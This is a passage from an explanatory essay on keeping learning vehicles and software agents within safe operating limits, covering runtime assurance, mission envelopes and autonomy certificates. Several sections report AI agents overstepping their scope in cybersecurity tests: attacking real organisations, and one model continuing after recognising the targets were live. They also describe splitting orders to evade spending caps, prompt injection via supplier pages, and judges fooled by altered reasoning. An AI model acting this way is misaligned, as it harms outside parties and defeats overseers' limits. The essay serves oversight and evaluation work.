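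Engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the planner. If the decision logic returns control as soon as the safety condition holds again, the planner can accelerate, be overridden and accelerate again. Because the shuttle can stop in less than 3 metres at 10 km/h, it could jerk towards the pedestrian until it is a few metres away without ever breaking the condition. Correcting the planner's commands gradually instead of switching control would reduce the jerking, as would waiting longer before handing control back, but the stopping condition does not require either.

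The backup controller is another weak point, because it can be difficult to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that verification with checks during operation. With this method, before the shuttle accepts the planner's next command, its backup controller could plan a complete stop from the position where that command would leave the shuttle. If the planned stop avoids every obstacle, the shuttle stores it and carries out the command. Otherwise, the shuttle carries out the last stop it stored, which has already passed the check.

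This arrangement needs no internal information about either controller, so both can be neural networks. Mehmood and colleagues proved that it is safe and applied it to groups of robots and of F-16 aircraft. In the aircraft case, the neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. This is good evidence that the logic works, but weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the proof holds for a mathematical model of how they move and the case studies are not records of real flights.

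Larger systems have several controllers that may all change. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract that lists what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Suppose the shuttle's steering guarantees to stay within 30 centimetres of the lane's centre, on the assumption that the shuttle never exceeds 30 km/h. If the speed controller learns to drive at 35 km/h, the steering's guarantee no longer holds, even though the steering has not changed. A switch on the speed controller would keep the assumption true, but only if somebody had already written the assumption down.

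### Domains that shrink when a part fails

Runtime assurance can return control after a brief intervention, but a damaged vehicle needs a longer-lasting restriction. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed the *restricted operational domain*, the part of the full ODD where a vehicle can still function in its present state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) recounts their example of a sensor failure that shortens a vehicle's detection range. The vehicle can no longer operate throughout its full ODD, but it can continue its mission in a smaller domain.

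The stopping formula shows what such a restriction could look like for the shuttle. With the same delay and braking as before, the distance it can see determines its highest safe speed:

| Detection distance | Highest speed at which the shuttle can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 15.7 m | 30 km/h |
| 14 m | 28 km/h |
| 10 m | 23 km/h |
| 5 m | 15 km/h |

If a fault cuts the detection distance from 14 metres to 5, the shuttle can finish its trip at 15 km/h instead of stopping in the road with passengers aboard. The same table covers the wet, unlit street, where the cameras detect objects only up to 10 metres away.

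*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes *µ-ODDs*, small domains in which a vehicle drives more slowly and carefully. It also describes an application of restricted domains to remotely driven trains. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), in 2024 Jiang and colleagues linked monitoring of the domain to degraded driving. In the same year, Lee and colleagues showed that when and how a vehicle stops after a fault affects safety. A vehicle with a fault is therefore better described by what it can still do than as "working" or "failed".

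Engineers have to prepare the smaller domains before anything breaks. If each of five components can either work or fail, there are 31 combinations with at least one failure. Engineers can reduce this number by grouping faults that have the same effect, since a broken camera and a fogged lens may both leave the shuttle with 5 metres of vision.

The shuttle also has to detect the fault. A disconnected camera is easy to detect, but a film of dirt may shorten the camera's range without triggering an error message, and the domain will then stay as large as before. Changes in learned behaviour are even harder to detect. After the shuttle learned to brake later, its cameras, brakes and computer all worked perfectly, so a system that diagnoses components would have found no reason to restrict the domain.

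### Conditions on plans and goals

The shuttle's domain permitted its detour through darker streets, but a domain with conditions on the shuttle's plan might not have. Rakow and colleagues build such conditions into their value-aligned operational design domains, which have two parts:

- **Scope of autonomy:** a ranking of goals, which specifies what the vehicle may sacrifice on its own for the sake of something more important. Goals at the same rank are treated as incomparable, and the vehicle may trade them off.
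- **Domain:** *entry* conditions for starting to operate under that ranking, *invariant* conditions that must hold throughout, and *exit* conditions that end it and name who takes over.

Before the vehicle acts on an entry or exit condition, its confidence that the condition holds must reach the level required for that condition.

In one example, a car is travelling on a highway to a place called Z. It may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic flow, none of which outranks the others. To enter the domain, the car must not be planning to leave the highway within the next 60 seconds. While in the domain, it must be on the highway in normal traffic, still be bound for Z, and not be planning to exit within 30 seconds.

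The car involves the driver in two cases. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer than planned, and if the car predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed this limit, it prompts the driver for a decision. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

A driver plans a 50-minute journey and will tolerate a delay of up to 10 minutes. The car could drive slowly behind a lorry to save fuel, or make room for merging traffic, and arrive after 58 minutes without asking the driver. Once it estimates an 85% chance that the journey will take more than 60 minutes, the driver decides whether to prioritise fuel or time.

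The reasoning behind these numbers is sensible, and other domains could copy it. The gap between 60 seconds for entry and 30 for exit prevents a car near a junction from repeatedly entering and leaving the domain. Requiring less confidence for the handover also makes sense, because a needless handover takes a little of the driver's attention, while a late one leaves the driver only a few seconds before the exit.

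Several of these conditions concern the car's planned actions, which cannot be checked with a rain gauge or a map. The town's shuttle could have a similar exit condition, such as needing approval from a person in its control room before it adopts a route where more than 20% of crossings are unlit. The detour would then need approval, because 50% of its crossings are unlit.

Rakow and colleagues present a design but do not report implementing or testing it. The confidence levels in their highway example illustrate the format and were not measured. Rakow and colleagues also leave important parts of the design open, including what it means for a vehicle to follow a ranking of goals. They suggest approximating this with a pattern over time, such as giving the environment priority over efficiency for more than half of the distance driven. A car could satisfy that condition by saving fuel wherever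 doing so did not slow it down and wasting fuel on the rest of the drive.

Learning creates another difficulty because it can change the program that makes the car's predictions, and 85% confidence may then mean something different. Inspectors could test this by taking every occasion when the car predicted an 85% chance of being late and checking whether it was late on about 85% of them. They would need many journeys, and would have to start again after each substantial change.

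A vehicle may also fail to recognise that two of its goals conflict. Rakow and colleagues describe a car that should save time and avoid making cyclists uncomfortable. It keeps overtaking them closely, which is legal, because it cannot detect their discomfort. No exit condition applies, because its readings show nothing wrong. Designers can improve its perception, prohibit close overtaking, or give travel time less weight, but only after a cyclist complains. Even then, a log of distance and speed may not explain the complaint, because the cause may have been splashing water.

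### Freezing the policy

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have so far started with models that do not change in service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and US approaches from the point of view of aircraft and equipment manufacturers. The FAA, the US regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Its initial approvals will focus on learned AI.

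One early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how to show compliance. The function has low criticality because the pilot can ignore the advice, so the case is a limited precedent for approving a network that flies the aircraft.

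The European regulator, EASA, currently bases its guidance on models that finish training before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA separates training from the use of the trained model on board and focuses on a static model under strict version control. Its main published guidance, the second issue of a concept paper from March 2024, concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from examples with correct answers, and sets initial objectives for learning from unlabelled data. For now, EASA keeps learned components out of the two most critical classes of aircraft function.

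EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. The draft adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that may operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, still used the second issue because the third could change.

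An engineer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it and install the frozen version, so including reinforcement learning does not by itself mean allowing aircraft to learn in flight. EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning but not learning during operation. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators explaining its approach, EASA (2026) did not announce any route to approving learning during operation either, although it did ask how an operator will detect worsening performance and shifts in the data after deployment.

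EASA is also still preparing its binding rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second was planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Stopping a model's training does not fully freeze its behaviour, which could change slightly when engineers move the model from the computers used for training to the smaller ones on an aircraft. To address this, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes an exact description of the trained model that engineers must preserve in the airborne version. The description omits the settings that controlled the training, since the model will not train again.

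A frozen policy also keeps its known faults. If the frozen shuttle fails to recognise a new type of wheelchair, it will make the same mistake at every crossing until the manufacturer installs an update, and approval for that update may take weeks.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation in the United States offers a way to shorten that wait. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device that uses AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts: the changes that the manufacturer expects to make, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA first issued this guidance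 in December 2024 and published a final version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

The shuttle's manufacturer could write a similar plan for its pedestrian detector, though the FDA's rules do not cover vehicles:

1. **Changes:** the manufacturer may retrain the detector with new images from the town, but may not change how the shuttle brakes.
2. **Method:** engineers train the new version away from the road and test it on a fixed set of images. They release it only if it detects at least as many pedestrians as the old version in every kind of light.
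3. **Effects:** the manufacturer assesses, among other things, whether a detector that sees more pedestrians might miss more cyclists.

An authority that accepted this plan would be approving both the test and the change. This would close the gap that California's rules leave for retrained software, without requiring the full test mileage again after every update, as long as the fixed images include the conditions in which a new version is likely to perform worse.

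A plan can also set a range within which a system adjusts itself. Suppose the shuttle is allowed to learn to brake up to 5 metres earlier than its approved policy specifies, but never later. Testers can examine both ends of the range. The latest permitted braking is the most dangerous for pedestrians, and the earliest may surprise the driver behind. If the shuttle is safe at both ends, it is probably safe in between, because each danger grows steadily towards one end of the range.

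This does not work for most learned policies. A neural network may contain millions of numbers, and even if no number may change by more than 1%, testers cannot tell which permitted combination is the worst. They would have to test each new version. One shuttle needs about 30 days of driving to test a version at a single type of crossing, so a policy that changed every night would be replaced long before its tests were finished. Engineers could use simulation or recorded trips, which are much faster but omit whatever the engineers failed to simulate or record.

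### What each remedy has to know

The remedies need very different information about the component that changes. The table applies them to the two changes that escaped the shuttle's domain monitor:

| Remedy | What it must know about the planner | Later braking | Darker detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Nothing internal, only its commands and the state of the shuttle | The backup brakes when the shuttle would otherwise be unable to stop | The monitor limits speed on each unlit street |
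| Shrinking domain | Whether a component has a recognised fault | No effect | No effect, since nothing has failed |
| Value-aligned domain | Its plans, goals and confidence | No effect unless a condition covers braking | A person takes over the choice if an exit condition covers the route |
| Frozen policy | Whether its version has changed | The habit cannot develop | No effect, since the policy is the same |
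| Advance approval | The new version and its test results | The tests block the habit if they include unlit crossings | No effect |

Of the five remedies, runtime assurance requires the least from the planner, so it is the most suitable for a component that nobody can inspect. Value-aligned domains require the most, because they work only if the planner produces a plan that other software can read, and a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not produce one. The case for combining remedies is strong, since a frozen policy with a stopping monitor would deal with both the habit and much of the danger on the detour. However, the shuttle could still choose the darker route permanently.

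### Measurable conditions and good judgement

An engineer can set acceptable values for distance, speed and software version before a trip, and a program can compare them with the actual values during the trip. This check does not depend on why the planner chose its action, so the same values give the same result even if the planner has changed.

Much of good driving does not take this form. Suppose a woman stands at the kerb beside a crossing, looking at her phone, as the shuttle approaches at 30 km/h. A careful driver would slow down in case she steps out, although she may only be waiting for a friend. The stopping monitor does not act, because the shuttle's path is clear.

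If a pedestrian steps out when the shuttle is 10 metres away, the backup monitor brakes immediately, but the shuttle still hits her at about 21 km/h. If the planner had slowed to 20 km/h when she first came into view, the shuttle would have stopped in about 8 metres. The monitor works correctly in both cases, and the outcome depends on the planner's judgement. If learning makes that judgement worse, the monitor will detect the change only when it is too late for the shuttle to stop.

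Engineers could train a second program to predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross and let the monitor use its predictions. That might help, but the second program would also be learned, so it would need the same evidence and the same protection from change as the planner.

They could also replace the judgement with a rule, such as slowing to 20 km/h whenever anyone is within a metre of the kerb. A monitor can enforce this rule regardless of what the planner has learned. But if people stand near the kerb on 300 of the shuttle's 1,000 daily passages, and someone is about to cross on only 60 of them, the shuttle will slow down needlessly 240 times a day. The town may well accept that for a shuttle. For an ambulance, the delay to the patient also matters, and a fixed-distance rule can't weigh it against the risk at the kerb.

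## Levels and domains for software agents

A *software agent* is an AI model with tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps. It can read web pages, run programs, send emails or buy goods. Its limits have to describe different things from a self-driving car's, because stopping distance and rain don't apply to it.

A buyer learns little about what a product does from the word "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. Systems that call tools, pursue an objective in several steps or adapt over time may all be called agents, although each kind needs different tests. Their survey treats autonomy as only one of five dimensions of an agent, alongside qualities such as learning and goal-directed behaviour.

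### What replaces roads and weather

Tools are the programs an agent can call, and they determine what it can do, as the shuttle's map determines which streets it can use. Data is what the agent can read, and the agent's accounts determine whose authority it acts under. A list of permitted actions narrows the use of each tool, since an agent that can email one supplier can otherwise email anyone. Limits on spending and duration restrict how much a mistake can cost and how long it can continue.

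Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use the term *mission envelope* for the delimited role and context in which people trust an agent. Suppose the town that runs the shuttle uses an agent to buy spare parts. A short envelope might look like this:

| Part of the envelope | Limit |
|---|---|
| Role | Buy spare parts for the town's shuttles |
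| Tools | Catalogue search, email, order form |
| Data | Parts in stock, supplier contracts, past prices |
| Accounts | One purchasing account; no new accounts |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes from 12 approved suppliers and order from them |
| Spending | Up to €500 per order and €2,000 a week; the purchasing officer must approve anything above either limit |
| Duration | Five working days per assignment |
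| Fallback | Stop ordering, save drafts and notify the purchasing officer |

As with the shuttle's domain, one failed condition puts the agent outside its envelope. Several of these conditions are easier to check than rain, because the order form contains the exact price, the supplier and the time. Others need inference. A program can confirm that an order costs €480, but it must interpret the description to tell whether the item is a shuttle part.

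An agent can get around a spending limit even when the limit is an exact number. If a set of brake parts costs €900, the agent could place two orders of €450 and stay within both spending limits without anyone approving the purchase. To prevent this, the town would have to add up all the orders for the same repair, just as the shuttle's manufacturer had to specify the period over which to average the rain.

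### Five levels named after the user

The envelope contains one rule about who decides, which is that the purchasing officer approves larger orders. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a whole scale on that question. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. Applied to the purchase of brake pads, the levels would work like this:

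| Level | User's role | Buying brake pads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer runs the purchase, and the agent looks up prices on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the agent divide the work, and the officer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the purchase, and asks for the officer's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the officer only for approval of important actions or help with something it cannot resolve |
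| 5 | Observer | The agent completes the purchase, and the officer can read the log or switch the agent off |

A level 5 agent accepts no corrections while it works. The observer can shut it down in an emergency but can't, for example, tell it to choose a different supplier.

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and the environment in which it operates. To illustrate this, they describe how one agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, would handle the same request at each of the five levels. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. This is a thought experiment, but it is enough to show that a developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, and can let a weak one do a simple job alone.

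The claim matters for setting limits because it means a company can't argue that its agent has to operate at level 5 just because the model is now good enough.

However, the user may be another AI agent rather than a person, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request. If the town's scheduling agent asked the procurement agent to buy brake pads, the scheduling agent could be the "approver" at level 4, so a town that wants a human to approve large orders has to specify that the approver must be human.

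A human approver doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. If the agent sends the officer 240 orders in an eight-hour day, the officer has two minutes for each and no time for other work. The agent would stay at level 4 even if the officer approved every order without reading it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for this level.

### Certificates for a maximum level

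Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make the levels useful to others. A certificate would specify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its environment and its technical specifications, such as its model, prompts and tools. The developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, which presents evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would run its own tests and then issue the certificate.

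The certificate would lapse if the specifications or the environment changed. A new tool that can alter a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor changes might get a faster review.

ALFUS scores the mission and the environment alongside human independence. Feng and colleagues leave both out of the level but name the environment in the certificate, much as SAE pairs a level with an operational design domain. A certificate also suits an authority better than an ALFUS score does, because it limits independence, whereas an ALFUS requirement sets the minimum that a mission needs.

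The proposed test fits the theory less well because its result can depend on capability, which is supposed to be separate from autonomy. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. Suppose that rate is 90%, and the procurement agent completes 70% of its purchases correctly alone and 92% when the officer can approve or reject its actions. The agent would be rated level 4. If a better model raised its success rate alone to 95%, the same design might be rated level 5.

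That would not happen if the order form blocked unapproved orders, because the agent would then fail the first round however good its model was. The test would be more useful if it also checked what the agent does when approval never arrives. An agent that was only told to ask for approval might proceed without it, and a level 4 certificate should not cover such an agent.

### Autonomy and agency on separate axes

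An agent's level of autonomy does not show how much harm it could do, so Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give agency its own five levels and plot the two scales against each other. For the procurement agent, the agency levels would be:

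- **Level 1:** it summarises catalogue pages that the officer supplies.
- **Level 2:** it also runs local checks, such as whether a part number is valid.
- **Level 3:** it searches suppliers' catalogues but can't change anything.
- **Level 4:** it creates draft orders that the officer can amend or delete.
- **Level 5:** it places binding orders and makes payments that are costly to reverse.

Whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who approved it. A payment to the wrong company is equally hard to recover whether the agent or the officer authorised it.

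Safin and Balta argue that designers can't choose the levels of autonomy and agency independently in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so it should have less power to take actions that nobody can undo. An agent that monitors prices day and night can reasonably have high autonomy because it only reads, while one that files binding contracts at a person's command can have high agency because the person directs each step. They think combining high autonomy with high agency faces the highest barriers to deployment. Their example is an agent that completes an entire procurement filing and writes to official records at every step without individual approval.

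The trade-off is convincing, but Safin and Balta draw it only as qualitative curves and give no method for calculating how much autonomy a designer must give up to add one level of agency. The levels are also too broad to serve as an envelope, because an agent that can spend €20 and one that can spend €2 million are both at agency level 5.

Their architectural tactics are closer to enforceable limits. With *tool fencing*, the tool rejects forbidden requests, so the order form would reject a thirteenth supplier whatever the model had concluded about its prices. Like the search robot's tether, fencing does not rely on the model following an instruction. With *write staging*, the agent creates a draft that becomes binding only after a separate step confirms it. A *checkpoint* stops the work at a fixed step for human review, while *escalation* stops it only when the agent finds that it can't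 proceed reliably.

In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public organisation uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email them to the right department. The original design had an expert review each classification. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers changed this so that an expert reviewed only low-confidence cases. Safin and Balta treat the emails as reversible because a human recipient can correct a mistake. That seems too generous for personal data, since correcting the mistake does not undo the disclosure to the wrong recipient.

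### What testers assume

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests could support such limits in military command and control, where agents might maintain a picture of enemy positions or propose how to allocate units. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the practices they derived eight assumptions that testers make about a system, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. The procurement agent shows what each could mean in a less dangerous setting:

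| Testers assume that | With the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | Two €400 orders look alike, but one uses up the money needed for brakes |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which catalogue pages to read |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | Someone adds a payment tool |
| Repeated trials come from a stable process | The same request leads to different suppliers |
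| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's notes alter its choices |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent starts to put price above delivery time |
| Parts behave in combination as they did alone | A budgeting agent and a purchasing agent rely on different stock figures |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Orders arrive faster than the officer can read them |

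They are mainly concerned with the reasoning that connects a test result to a decision. Even if the test and the requirement are both sound, a pass means little if the agent in service differs from the one tested in the laboratory, as the shuttle did after it learned to brake later.

For the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. Three concern what the agent may do, three concern change over time, and four concern groups of agents. Richard and colleagues largely leave human supervision for later work because judging it requires experiments with people.

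Richard and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work and from published descriptions of tests, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have answers. Their analysis is therefore a good guide to where a test might mislead, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Changes that leave the version number alone

The most difficult changes for a mission envelope are those that happen without a new software version. Unlike the shuttle, whose behaviour stayed fixed once its policy was frozen, an agent can change its behaviour even with a frozen model, because the model also acts on what the agent has stored.

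Suppose one approved supplier delivers a part late, and the procurement agent writes a note that the supplier is unreliable. For the next year it asks only the other 11 approved suppliers for quotes. Every order stays within the envelope and the model is the one the town tested, but a single late delivery has changed how the agent chooses. If the excluded supplier was usually the cheapest, the town pays more and no monitor raises an alert.

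Richard and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships across handovers between teams of naval officers. The agent passes on its own inferences along with the original observations, and the new team can't tell them apart. Wiping the memory at each handover would restore the tested state but remove the continuity the agent was used for. A better remedy is to label every stored item with its source and date, though Richard and colleagues find that operators rarely record them.

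Each new tool would give testers more to cover. The envelope's three tools allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten calls. A fourth tool raises that to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, even before counting the different contents of each email or order. If an agent can find and connect new tools itself, the town may not know that its earlier tests have become incomplete.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment where a malicious user got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when used alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a strong reason to retest all the agents together when someone adds a new one, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

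Goals are harder to monitor than memory or tools because agents are supposed to adjust their priorities. Suppose the procurement agent postpones an order for brake pads. It may have a good reason, such as a lower price starting on Monday and enough pads to last the town until then, or it may have come to treat low spending as the goal. The postponed order looks the same in both cases. To tell which it was, an officer would need a record of the agent's reasons, and even that might not reflect what determined its choice.

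### Declared and enforced limits in two tests

Two July 2026 disclosures about cybersecurity tests show how much can depend on whether anything enforces a limit. In these tests, evaluators measure agents' skills by having them attack practice systems.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes a test in which AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

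The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

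The evaluators therefore expected a limit that neither the agents' instructions nor the network settings imposed. AISI had provided internet access so that agents could download software for the task, but it also let them contact people. In ISO's terms, internet access was a broad attribute that included everything below it. AISI is now adding finer network access controls, as well as monitoring that can block actions during a run. An enforced limit did surround AISI's own systems, but no agent tried to break out, so the incident provides no evidence of how strong that limit was.

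A declared operating condition can also be false. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The practice environment had been declared isolated, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet while the agents worked on basic "capture-the-flag" exercises.

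CyberScoop reports that the three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, stopped once it concluded that the target was real. It is encouraging that one model stopped, but a network setting would have applied equally to all three.

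### How often agents leave their scope

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%), 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models.

These percentages are not reliable estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one connected series and some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. Even if the runs had been independent, 44 without an incident would be weak evidence, since a group of models that left its scope in 6.6% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of that result.

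Anthropic's own count was six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, according to Willison (2026), a software developer's blog. That rate is far lower than AISI's 10 in 122, but the two can't be compared directly. AISI's figure covers only agents with internet access, whereas Anthropic's covers every run it reviewed, presumably including many with no route to a real system.

Anthropic later put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what the company calls "concerning rates". They took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems, and it is hard to know whether the models would have stopped if the targets had been real.

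Benchmarks offer more controlled evidence. Richard and colleagues cite 2025 work by Arike and others in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Li and others in which many leading models broke constraints when doing so helped them achieve the result, and newer generations were not reliably safer. The finding about newer generations is consistent with Anthropic's improvement, since a model can get better in one scenario without improving generally, but it is a reason not to assume that the next model will solve the problem.

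None of these measurements covers an ordinary purchasing agent with a clear envelope. They show that agents can leave their intended scope without being asked to, but the town could not use these results to predict how often its own agent would.

### Why driving domains transfer poorly

Richard and colleagues consider operational design domains a useful model for agents, and suggest that testers sample from a declared operating space instead of trying to list every behaviour. But they give two reasons why the method may not transfer well to military command. Engineers can largely describe roads, weather and speeds in advance, whereas a military campaign is contested and much harder to specify. The enemy will also try to mislead the system.

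A procurement agent operates in an easier setting, but it may face deliberate deception, which a shuttle does not face when it measures rainfall. A dishonest supplier can write a catalogue page to influence the agent. Text that the agent reads as information may also contain instructions, which the model may follow. Checking that the page has the right format and comes from an approved supplier would not detect them.

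The pairwise tests that saved effort with the shuttle may also fail here. They work if most faults depend on only a few conditions at once, and Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this for agents. A mistake in an agent's fifth step may depend on everything it read in the first four.

### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues therefore recommend trusting an agent only in a specific role, such as giving advice or planning, rather than making one claim about the whole system. For the town, the claim "this agent can request quotes for shuttle parts" would be much easier to support than "this agent is safe for procurement".

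Evaluators also need to examine how the agent got its result. The agent might buy the right brake pads at a good price, but get the discount by showing one supplier another's confidential quote. A test that checked only the order would pass it. Some evaluators use a second AI model to judge the steps, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Where possible, evaluators should check the recorded actions instead of the agent's explanation of them.

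A program can check each request for a consequential action against a rule before the tool carries it out, much as runtime assurance checks a planner's commands. Refusing an order is easier than stopping a shuttle in traffic, but a refusal halfway through a job can still cause harm, for example if the agent has already cancelled the old supply contract when the program refuses the new one. The envelope's fallback should therefore cover unfinished transactions.

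Some proposed contracts for agents guarantee compliance only with a stated probability, which can sound stricter than it is. If an agent complies on 99.9% of its steps and the steps are independent, the probability that it completes 200 steps without a violation is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A rule that the order form enforces does not become less reliable in this way as the task gets longer.

Finally, Richard and colleagues want evidence to expire and someone to be responsible for renewing it. The town could make the purchasing officer responsible for retesting its agent after three months, 500 orders or any new tool, whichever came first. It could also keep a copy of the agent with its original memory and give both versions the same requests. If the copy asked all 12 suppliers for quotes and the working agent asked only 11, the officer would see the effect of the note about the late delivery.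 Richard and colleagues leave open how large a difference should trigger a new approval.

### Can an open-ended task have a domain?

The case for adopting domains is stronger for software than the comparison with roads suggests. The town controls which tools its agent has, so it can make many unlisted actions impossible, whereas nobody could keep every unlisted event off the shuttle's streets. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, recommends governing agents this way, through "what authorities they possess" and which actions need approval.

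A spending limit also holds when the agent's reasoning changes. As long as the order form is the agent's only way to spend money and correctly enforces the limit, unapproved orders can't cost the town more than €2,000 a week.

The opposing argument is that people use agents to find solutions nobody listed. Suppose a shuttle needs a part that its manufacturer no longer makes. A good buyer might contact a museum, a scrapyard or a retired mechanic, but the envelope forbids all three. If the town instead lets the agent contact "anyone who may have the part", it permits the useful email to the scrapyard, but also many emails it would never have approved.

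Richard and colleagues give a military example of why listing types of action does not solve this. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to reassign the unit protecting the main force an hour before an attack. Both are reassignments of one unit, so a list that permits the first also permits the second. Someone could add a rule about protective units, but only after thinking of the case.

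A general-purpose tool makes the problem worse. A web browser or a program that runs arbitrary code is a single entry in an envelope, but an agent can use it to place orders, open accounts and send messages that the rest of the envelope forbids. If the procurement agent had a browser, the €500 limit on the order form would no longer cover all its spending.

It would be better for the town to limit the effects it can measure, such as money spent, people contacted and records changed, and let the agent search freely within those limits. When looking for the discontinued part, the agent could read any scrapyard's website but would need the officer's approval before writing to a scrapyard. This would slow down some good purchases. The agent could also stay within its limits and still spend its full €2,000 on parts that don't fit the shuttle.
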